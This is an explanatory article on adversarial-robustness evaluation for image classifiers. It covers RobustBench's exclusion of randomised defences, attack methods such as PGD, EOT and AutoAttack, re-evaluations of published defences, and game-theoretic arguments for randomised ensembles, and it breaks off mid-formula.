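# Should adversarial-robustness leaderboards exclude randomised defences?

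## How robustness is measured and where randomness enters

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels have been changed by amounts no person would notice. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, and public leaderboards rank the defended models by how often they stay correct under attack. The best-known leaderboard, RobustBench, admits only deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input. It excludes randomised defences, which draw random numbers while they classify, so their answer to the same input can change from run to run. Whether a leaderboard should exclude them depends on how robustness is measured and how randomness affects the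 measurement.

### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Let $x$ be an input with correct label $y$, and let $f$ be a classifier that computes a score for each class and answers with the highest-scoring one. The attacker may add to $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ from a fixed collection $\Delta$, the perturbation set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, call a perturbation successful when it belongs to $\Delta$ and

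$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y .$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no successful perturbation exists. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\}.$$

The zero perturbation belongs to $\Delta$, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary "clean" accuracy. The formula also requires $f$ to give one answer per input, which only deterministic models do.

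The size of $\Delta$ is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each image consists of 3,072 such values, and each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the budget, so there are still roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images around a single photograph.

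Nobody can try every perturbation. Methods that reason about the network's structure are faster than enumeration, but they can still be too slow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (the most common type), and that a verifier that always reaches a definite answer takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, researchers put bounds on robust accuracy. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed one. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. The share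 of correctly classified images with a certificate is a lower bound, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains.

Occasionally the bounds almost meet. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier designed for certification. The classifier was provably robust on 93.32% of the test images and still classified 93.96% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, which are 0.64 points apart. The developers' own attack had given a figure of 96.38%, at least 2.4 points too high. For most models the gap is far wider because certificates often greatly understate robustness, so RobustBench ranks models by upper bounds alone.

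Every fault in the attack therefore counts in the model's favour. A model can rank highly because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack is bad at finding them, and the score looks the same either way.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks search with gradients. The reference method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) treated as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. PGD needs a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images.

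1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives for every colour value the direction that increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project: pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid colour range.
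5. Repeat from step 2, typically for somewhere between ten and a thousand rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 together are the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. Suppose a value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. A random start might put it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

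PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest possible loss. Mądry and colleagues trusted it because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that higher maxima might exist in isolated spots, but said a gradient-based search would struggle to find them. The networks they tested were deterministic and had usable gradients, whereas many later defences are randomised, lack usable gradients, or both.

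### Gradient masking, standard attacks and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it can cause an attack to miss those examples.

Croce and Hein give a very clean example, with no randomness in it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, the gradient is

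$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change which class scores highest, so no answer changes. But for a correctly classified image, $p_y$ moves towards 1 and every other $p_i$ towards 0, so both terms of the gradient shrink and the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model with very large scores had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD variant with this loss, but only 40.22% under a set of four different attacks. Dividing the model's scores by a constant restored much of PGD's strength.

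Masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. The defences' developers had all claimed that they could withstand a white-box attack, meaning one by someone who knows the model's design and parameters. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. For example, random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or a larger budget may not help the attacker.

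These failures explain why the field distinguishes two ways of testing. A standard attack is a fixed program that evaluators run unchanged on every model, which keeps the scores comparable. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after studying how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive testing as indispensable, since existing attacks and their default settings were developed against existing defences and may well fail on a new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* how hard it is to do properly. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they tested, although nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen,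 and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Adaptive scores are also harder to compare, because they depend partly on the skill and patience of whoever built the attack.

### Kinds of randomised defence

Randomised defences differ in where they add randomness. Some transform the input. One 2018 defence rescales each image to a random size and pads it with a random border before classification, and a later one, BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), applies a random selection of image operations in random order. Others inject noise into the image or the network. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, switches off randomly chosen neurons on every run. A defence can also vary the model itself, by picking one network from a set or by sampling the network's weights from a probability distribution. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*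 (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) mentions several schemes that sample weights in this way.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority vote, which makes a certificate possible. Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds enough noise to the incoming image to mask the adversarial pattern, has the diffusion model clean it up, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure is the main example. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a defence of this type, reports that both adding and removing the noise involve random numbers, and that the removal can take several hundred steps.

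A white-box attacker on a randomised defence knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the values that will come up. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep these values secret, like a cryptographic key, provided the defence draws fresh numbers each time. A single random vector that the defence adds to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing outputs.

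### What random draws do to the gradient

$f_r$ is the model when its random numbers take the value $r$. PGD's second step now returns the gradient for one particular $r$, but the model will use a different $r$ when it classifies the finished image. PGD therefore follows the useful direction plus noise.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the gradient for one colour value averages +0.1 over all draws, and that single draws follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and reaching 98% takes about 400 draws.

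Randomness also affects the last stage of an attack, when the evaluator checks whether the image fools the model, because a single wrong answer may be bad luck. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that checks with a single purification give high-variance estimates. It also reports that rechecking the images from an earlier attack on diffusion purification gave substantially higher robust accuracy than the attack had originally indicated. A single check can therefore make a defence look too weak, while noisy gradients can make it look too strong.

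### Expectation over transformation

The usual remedy for the noisy gradient is to average it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They designed it for physical objects, where camera angle, distance and lighting vary randomly. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. EOT also applies directly to models that are themselves randomised.

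The attacker gives up on beating any particular draw and tries to shift the model's average output, $\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]$. If $r$ takes finitely many values with probabilities $p(r)$, that average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] = \nabla_x \sum_r p(r)\,f_r(x) = \sum_r p(r)\,\nabla_x f_r(x) = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x f_r(x)].$$

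For continuous random numbers an integral replaces the sum, and the same exchange holds under mild smoothness conditions. Nobody can compute the right-hand side exactly for a large network, but anyone can sample it. With $m$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$,

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

PGD then proceeds as before, using this average instead of the single gradient. In practice the attacker usually averages the gradient of the loss, and the same argument applies.

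The derivation assumes that the probabilities $p(r)$ do not depend on $x$. Stochastic activation pruning does not strictly satisfy this, since the chance of dropping a neuron depends on how active the image makes it, but the approximation was good enough to attack the defence. The defence's designers had tested it with a single gradient step on a single draw. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients averaged ten draws per step and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The same study reduced the random resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though it counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten. That defence's designers had considered an attack over so many random choices computationally impossible.

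EOT's estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is noisy. Its standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Sitawarin and colleagues connect this to a standard result in optimisation, that for smooth, convex problems the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. Neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why an attacker with noisy gradients needs many more steps as well as more draws.

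Using $m$ random draws per step multiplies the number of gradient computations by $m$. A PGD run of 100 steps on a deterministic model needs 100 gradient computations per image. With $m=20$, the setting that Croce and Hein used for randomised models, it needs 2,000 per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *NADD* uses 200 steps with 20 draws, which makes 4,000 per image, and for diffusion purification each of those must pass through the whole denoising process. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a purification defence with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two A100 data-centre processors. *MEFA* puts the standard evaluation of one iterative purification defence at 13 minutes per image. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 90 days on the same hardware.

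The published score of a randomised defence depends on how many draws the attack uses per step, and evaluators don't know when to stop adding draws. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence of its own, measured robust accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Accuracy fell with each increase, by about 19 points in total at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 still removed 6.34 points, so 20 draws were evidently not enough.

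A large $m$ is not always necessary. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues revisited defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They found that ordinary attacks without averaging also broke many of them, as long as the attacks took more and smaller steps. This makes sense because noise that points a different way at each step partly cancels over many steps. EOT helped only when the defence was random enough.

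An evaluator who sees an attack fail therefore has to find out whether the defence is strong or the gradient is too noisy. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers at one draw and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, it probably needs fixing. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate drops.

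## The case for admitting only deterministic models

RobustBench's maintainers accept a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, its forward pass (the computation from image to answer) is fully deterministic, and that pass contains no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues adopted these restrictions after noticing that many defences that adaptive attacks later broke had resisted standard attacks for the same few reasons. In their view, a defence that violates one of the restrictions usually makes gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

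### The reasons for each restriction

Zero gradients arise, for example, when a defence rounds colour values to a few coarse levels. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. An evaluator can switch to attacks that don't use gradients, but these are generally weaker. The alternative is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but treats the rounding as a smooth function when computing the gradient. BPDA is hard to standardise because the evaluator has to choose a suitable smooth function for each defence. The maintainers also knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so they had little to lose by excluding such models.

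A defence with an optimisation loop solves a small optimisation problem for every image it receives. For example, it might search for a cleaned-up version of the image or adjust the network's own parameters before answering. The attacker's gradient has to pass backwards through every round of that search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Evaluators usually have to design special losses by hand instead.

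Croce and colleagues give three reasons for excluding randomised defences. First, EOT, the usual remedy for noisy gradients, often works but may not be sufficient, and they cite thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Second, the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. Third, random draws add variance to the attacker's gradient estimates and make standard attacks much less effective. Randomness also affects black-box attacks, which query the model without access to its parameters and compare its outputs for slightly different images. The attacker can't tell whether a difference came from the image or the draw.

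A better attack could overcome the problems with EOT and noisy gradients, but even with a perfect attack, the leaderboard's maintainers would have to decide how to score an image that the model gets right seven times out of ten. That depends on what the leaderboard should measure.

The maintainers acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that certificates can be derived from it. But they object that no standard evaluation has been shown to work across the excluded techniques, so each new defence would need its own time-consuming adaptive attack. They thought it "more important that the robustness evaluation is reliable" than that the leaderboard be open to every defence.

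This is a sensible priority for a ranking. If a weak model gets a score of 90%, it ranks above every correctly measured model, and researchers may then spend months building on the wrong idea. Excluding a good defence also has drawbacks, and the maintainers admit that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and could discourage research in certain directions. They call the restrictions unavoidable but promise to lift them if reliable standard evaluations become available.

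That promise depends on somebody developing the missing evaluation, and the rule makes this a little harder. RobustBench also distributes many of its listed models in a collection called the Model Zoo, partly so that researchers can test new attacks on many different defences. Researchers developing a standard attack on randomised defences won't find a comparable collection of them there.

### AutoAttack's four attacks and its warnings

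The restrictions are designed around AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

The sequence begins with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. Next comes APGD-DLR, which works in the same way but uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class, $w$ the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ the highest and third-highest scores overall. The basic form of this loss is

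$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{w-z_y}{s_1-s_3} .$$

Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class scores 5. The loss is then $(3-5)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it, so the inflated scores that mask the cross-entropy gradient don't mask this one. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image towards one wrong class at a time.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses only the model's output scores, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

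AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) fixes every setting in advance, so nobody has to tune it for a new classifier. The targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB each try nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and colleagues' software documentation demonstrates the sequence on 50 images, using only the two APGD attacks. The model classified 46 of the images correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those, leaving 27 (54%). APGD-DLR then fooled it on one of the 27, which lowered robust accuracy to 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had left robust accuracy at 58%.

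This bookkeeping relies on the model being deterministic. Once an attack finds an image that fools a deterministic model, that image will always fool it, so the evaluator can cross it off. With a randomised model, one unlucky draw could lead the evaluator to cross off an image that the model nearly always classifies correctly. Randomness in the attack is much less of a problem. AutoAttack uses random starting points and Square Attack searches at random, but the results were very similar when the maintainers repeated the evaluation of four models with four random seeds.

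AutoAttack also warns that its result may be wrong if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack is a black-box attack and has less information than the gradient-based attacks, so if it finds adversarial examples that they missed, the model's gradients are probably misleading. The maintainers added this check after Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of a deterministic defence by more than ten points. Since September 2021 the program has also checked whether a model breaks the restrictions, including the one on randomness.

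### What an entrant has to supply

A new entry needs a public paper that describes the method, though a preprint is enough. Its developers must also share the model's checkpoint, the file that holds its trained parameters. Developers who want to keep it private can send it to the maintainers, who then list the model on the leaderboard but leave it out of the Model Zoo. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the developers' figures.

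Developers who have run AutoAttack on their own model can temporarily get it listed without a checkpoint, but the maintainers mark the result "unverified" and may remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

For each model, the leaderboard reports the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from any evaluation. The two figures are often very close. In the 2021 edition, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 66.56%, which its developers obtained by combining AutoAttack with another attack. Another column flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. The maintainers run adaptive attacks on flagged models and encourage outsiders to do the same and report any lower scores through a form in the repository.

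RobustBench's website describes standard and adaptive evaluations as complementary. Its maintainers think that robustness can mostly be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks, but only if the leaderboard restricts the models it accepts. The leaderboard's second column catches some of the cases where AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

Determinism also makes it easy to check outsiders' corrections to a leaderboard score. An attacker who claims to have lowered a model's score can share the adversarial images, and anyone with the checkpoint can confirm the result by classifying each image once. For a randomised model, both sides would first have to agree on how many times to run it on each image and how many errors count as a successful attack.

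### The contests of 2018

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 let attacks query each model up to 1,000 times per image. AIcrowd's *Challenge rules* required every classifier to make deterministic decisions, keep no memory of earlier queries, and process one image at a time.

The RobustBench maintainers themselves point to another contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed it to test whether models could reliably tell birds from bicycles. A warm-up phase would test models against three fixed attacks, and an open contest between attackers and defenders would follow. The first attack tried rotations and shifts of the image by brute force. The second, SPSA, estimated the gradient numerically from the model's outputs. The third, the boundary attack, used only the model's final decision and moved along the border between the two classes to find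 an adversarial example closer to the original image.

Brown and colleagues expected people to submit "uninteresting defenses" that beat only these particular attacks, and they built one in a few lines of code as a demonstration. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the image, runs an ordinary classifier, and replaces the scores with a 1 for the winning class and a 0 for the other. The noise slightly moves the border between the classes on every run, so the boundary attack can't locate it reliably. The all-or-nothing output hides the small changes in score that SPSA needs to estimate a gradient. They report that the defence completely stopped both of these attacks, but not the brute-force search, even though it did nothing to make the classifier better at recognising birds.

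RobustBench's restrictions would exclude this defence twice over, since it is random and its gradients are zero. But Brown and colleagues drew a different conclusion from it. They saw it as the reason to have human attackers. In the planned contest, defenders would publish their code, attackers could submit any image that human judges found unambiguous, and a model could abstain when it was unsure. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. To be eligible, a defence had to

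- classify 80% of a set of clean images perfectly,
- withstand all the adversarial images submitted so far,
- process at least one image per minute on a specified graphics processor,
- come as readable code.

None of these conditions ruled out randomness. The trivial defence shows that a fixed attack can't be trusted on every model. A leaderboard can respond by either restricting the models it admits or letting the attack vary, and RobustBench mainly restricts the models.

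Restricting which models can enter suits a permanent leaderboard better. The code repository for the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* challenge lists an entry from December 2019 that scored 100% on every warm-up attack. The organisers were still verifying it and preparing to launch the main contest. That contest required paid attackers, human judges and a review board, whereas RobustBench's maintainers can evaluate a new model by running a program.

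### A more convincing version of the trivial defence

The 2018 example is a toy, but Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a similar combination of noise and gradient masking in ordinary-looking models. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the new part, in very small steps, for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely changed the images. Gradient-based attacks mostly failed on the combined model, even though every part of it was differentiable.

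They then built a randomised ensemble from three such models, one of which is picked at random for each query. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, the most extreme results came from classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) at a smaller budget:

| | Single model | Randomised ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 94.4% |
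| After AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After adding Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| After an attack that bypasses the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

To bypass the defence, Boytsov and colleagues created adversarial images against the classifier alone and then fed them to the full model. They found that the ensemble's apparent accuracy of 90.8%, which would have put it far ahead of every model on the leaderboard, was at least 72 points too high.

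The denoiser was enough to defeat the gradient-based attacks on both the single model and the ensemble. Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, still worked on the single model, but the ensemble's random choice of network made it almost useless there. A ban on randomised defences would have allowed the single model, and AutoAttack would still have overstated its robustness by almost 26 points. But Square Attack's 51-point improvement would have triggered the warning. AutoAttack's version for randomised models omits Square Attack, so it can't give that warning.

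Boytsov and colleagues applied AutoAttack to a randomised model without knowing that it could fail on such models. AutoAttack detects randomness and displays a message recommending its version for randomised models, but they describe this message as "easy-to-miss". A leaderboard rule that admits only deterministic models is harder to overlook.

Randomness on its own did not defeat AutoAttack in their experiments. They also built random ensembles from three different kinds of network, without any denoiser. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD. So the rule excludes some models that AutoAttack can measure well, but the evaluator can't know in advance which ones.

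### Defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues later re-evaluated nine of the models that the restriction on optimisation loops excludes, using white-box attacks adapted to each (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, 2022). Their results are a useful test of the policy. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Static model" means the same classifier without the defence, and classification time per image is given relative to that model.

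| How the defence works | Random | Cost | Reported | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | no | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations (budget 2/255) | no | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image to meet a hand-crafted objective, with added noise | yes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
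| Alters the image to meet a hand-crafted objective, without noise | no | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the image using a self-supervised objective | no | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image in a single learned step | no | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alters the image over many learned steps | no | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alters the image with the help of other images | yes | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
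| Cleans the image with a generative model | yes | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers overstated their defences' robustness, by between 4.7 and 52.5 points. Four of the defences weakened the underlying classifier, and one made no difference. The other four improved classifiers that started with little or no robustness, but stayed well below the best static models. If RobustBench had accepted the published figures, it would have ranked several of these defences far too high.

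Weak attacks caused only some of the errors. The differential-equation defence forced its developers to use AutoAttack, a reliable tool, in an unusual way. As well as running it directly, they generated adversarial images on the static model and transferred them to the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, and the static model was fairly robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this procedure on 1,000 images. When they instead maximised the loss on every image before transferring it, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

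The nine evaluations also used eight different combinations of attack methods, which supports the maintainers' claim that there was no standard attack for such defences.

The study is much weaker evidence about randomness. Only three of the nine defences draw random numbers, and their papers overstated robustness by 4.7, 5.4 and 36.0 points. The two largest overstatements, 47.3 and 52.5 points, were for defences that use no randomness. The only large improvement over a static model, from 0% to 33.7%, came from a randomised defence, although it took 176 times as long to classify an image. All nine defences optimise at test time, so the results are little evidence about defences that use randomness alone.

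Croce is the first author of both this study and the RobustBench paper. In 2022 he and his co-authors wrote that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". They did not conclude from their results on nine defences that all test-time defences should be excluded permanently. They still considered such defences a promising direction and published recommendations for evaluating them.

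### The rule in 2026

The software documentation available in May 2026 still contained all three restrictions, and RobustBench's website repository uses the same wording. In both versions, the maintainers acknowledge that defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, can be an exception to the general pattern of making attacks harder without adding robustness. The entry rule still requires a forward pass with no randomness, even for these defences.

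RobustBench has no separate track for randomised models. Entrants can choose among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and among three kinds of robustness: to perturbations with a limit on each colour value, to perturbations with a limit on their overall size, and to common corruptions such as fog. The RobustBench paper mentioned a standard evaluation for test-time defences as a possible project, but that has not become a track either.

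The boundary seems to have been flexible in one case. The documentation ranks a model with a differential-equation layer 17th on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 64.20%. The model uses the same method as the first defence in the table above, which the 2022 study classed as optimising at test time.

The lack of change may reflect limited upkeep as much as a considered judgement about newer attacks. According to a record from late August 2025, Croce and colleagues' code repository was last changed on 31 March 2025. Version 1.1.1 of the package, released in April 2025, was still current in May 2026.

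## The case for a separate track for randomised defences

A leaderboard could keep its deterministic ranking and add a second table that ranks randomised defences only against each other. This would be worthwhile only if randomness can make a model harder to fool, not just harder to evaluate. Game theory shows that it can, under conditions that matter for a leaderboard.

### Two classifiers and a coin

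Take one image and two deterministic classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that both label it correctly. Within the budget, a perturbation $\delta_1$ fools $f_1$ and another, $\delta_2$, fools $f_2$, but no perturbation fools both. Each classifier on its own has a robust accuracy of 0 on this image, because an attacker who knows which one is running sends the matching perturbation. Now let the model toss a fair coin for every query, running $f_1$ on heads and $f_2$ on tails. The attacker has to choose before the coin lands:

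| Attacker sends | Heads: $f_1$ runs | Tails: $f_2$ runs | Accuracy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | wrong | right | 50% |
| $\delta_2$ | right | wrong | 50% |

The model is right half the time on each query, although an attacker who can keep trying will soon get an error.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, compare this situation to the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They work with adversarial risk, the average error rate when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input without knowing the draw. For a deterministic model, this is simply 1 minus robust accuracy. If a model draws its classifier $h$ from a distribution $\mu$, its adversarial risk is

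$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big].$$

They prove that this equals the average risk of the individual classifiers minus a "matching penny gap". For one input, the gap is the total probability of all the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool together. In the coin-toss example, the gap is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. It can still be worse than its best member, which a defender could use instead.

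In theory the gain can be as large as 100 points. One of their examples, in two dimensions, places the input at the centre of a circle whose radius is the attacker's budget. Every classifier divides the plane along a straight line that just touches the circle. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input to the spot where its line touches the circle, so each has a robust accuracy of 0%. But no spot fools two classifiers, so if the model picks its line at random from all directions, the attacker has no chance of guessing the right spot and expected accuracy is 100%. Real networks are much less favourable, because an adversarial image that fools one network often fools others too.

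### Pinot's theorems and the attack that followed

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as a game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an attacker, who picks a perturbation for every input. It proves that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which would be a pair of non-random choices that neither player wants to change. Whatever attack the defender trains against, a different one then works better. The paper also proves that for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, a randomised mixture can do better. To build the mixture, the defender works out the best attack on $h_1$, finds the best classifier $h_2$ against that attack, and then uses $h_1$ most of the time and $h_2$ otherwise.

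The paper's toy example shows why mixing classifiers can work. An attacker can fool the best ordinary classifier on 8 points of a small data set. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects 5 of those points but exposes 4 others, leaving 7 that the attacker can fool. A half-and-half mixture of classifiers leaves 2 points that the attacker can always fool and 9 that the attacker can fool half the time, for an average of 6.5.

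The theorems assume that there are only two classes and that the attacker doesn't randomise. They also assume that the attacker is penalised, either for how many inputs it moves or for how far it moves them. Without a penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker moves every input as far as possible towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing about it. Leaderboard attacks carry no such penalty, so the theorem about mixtures doesn't directly apply to the robust accuracy that RobustBench reports. Any advantage from randomising would have to appear under attack, since *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that randomising cannot improve the best achievable ordinary accuracy.

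Pinot and colleagues built a mixture that ran an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples against the first, the other 20%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 80% instead of 83%. Because the mixture had only two networks, they could compute EOT's average exactly, so sampling noise did not weaken the attack.

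The result didn't hold up. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that averaging the classifiers' gradients can mislead an attack. Suppose that moving an input 1 unit right fools $f_1$, moving it 1 unit up fools $f_2$, and the attacker may move it 1.2 units in any direction. The average gradient points diagonally, so the attack moves the input 0.85 units right and 0.85 units up, which fools neither classifier. The evaluator records 100% accuracy, although moving the input only to the right would have lowered it to 50%.

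Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, adjusts the perturbation to fool each network in the mixture, one at a time. It keeps each change unless the mixture's average accuracy goes up. Under ARC, mixtures trained with Pinot's method were less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $P$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. Mixing helps if and only if

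$$P > |\eta_1-\eta_2| ,$$

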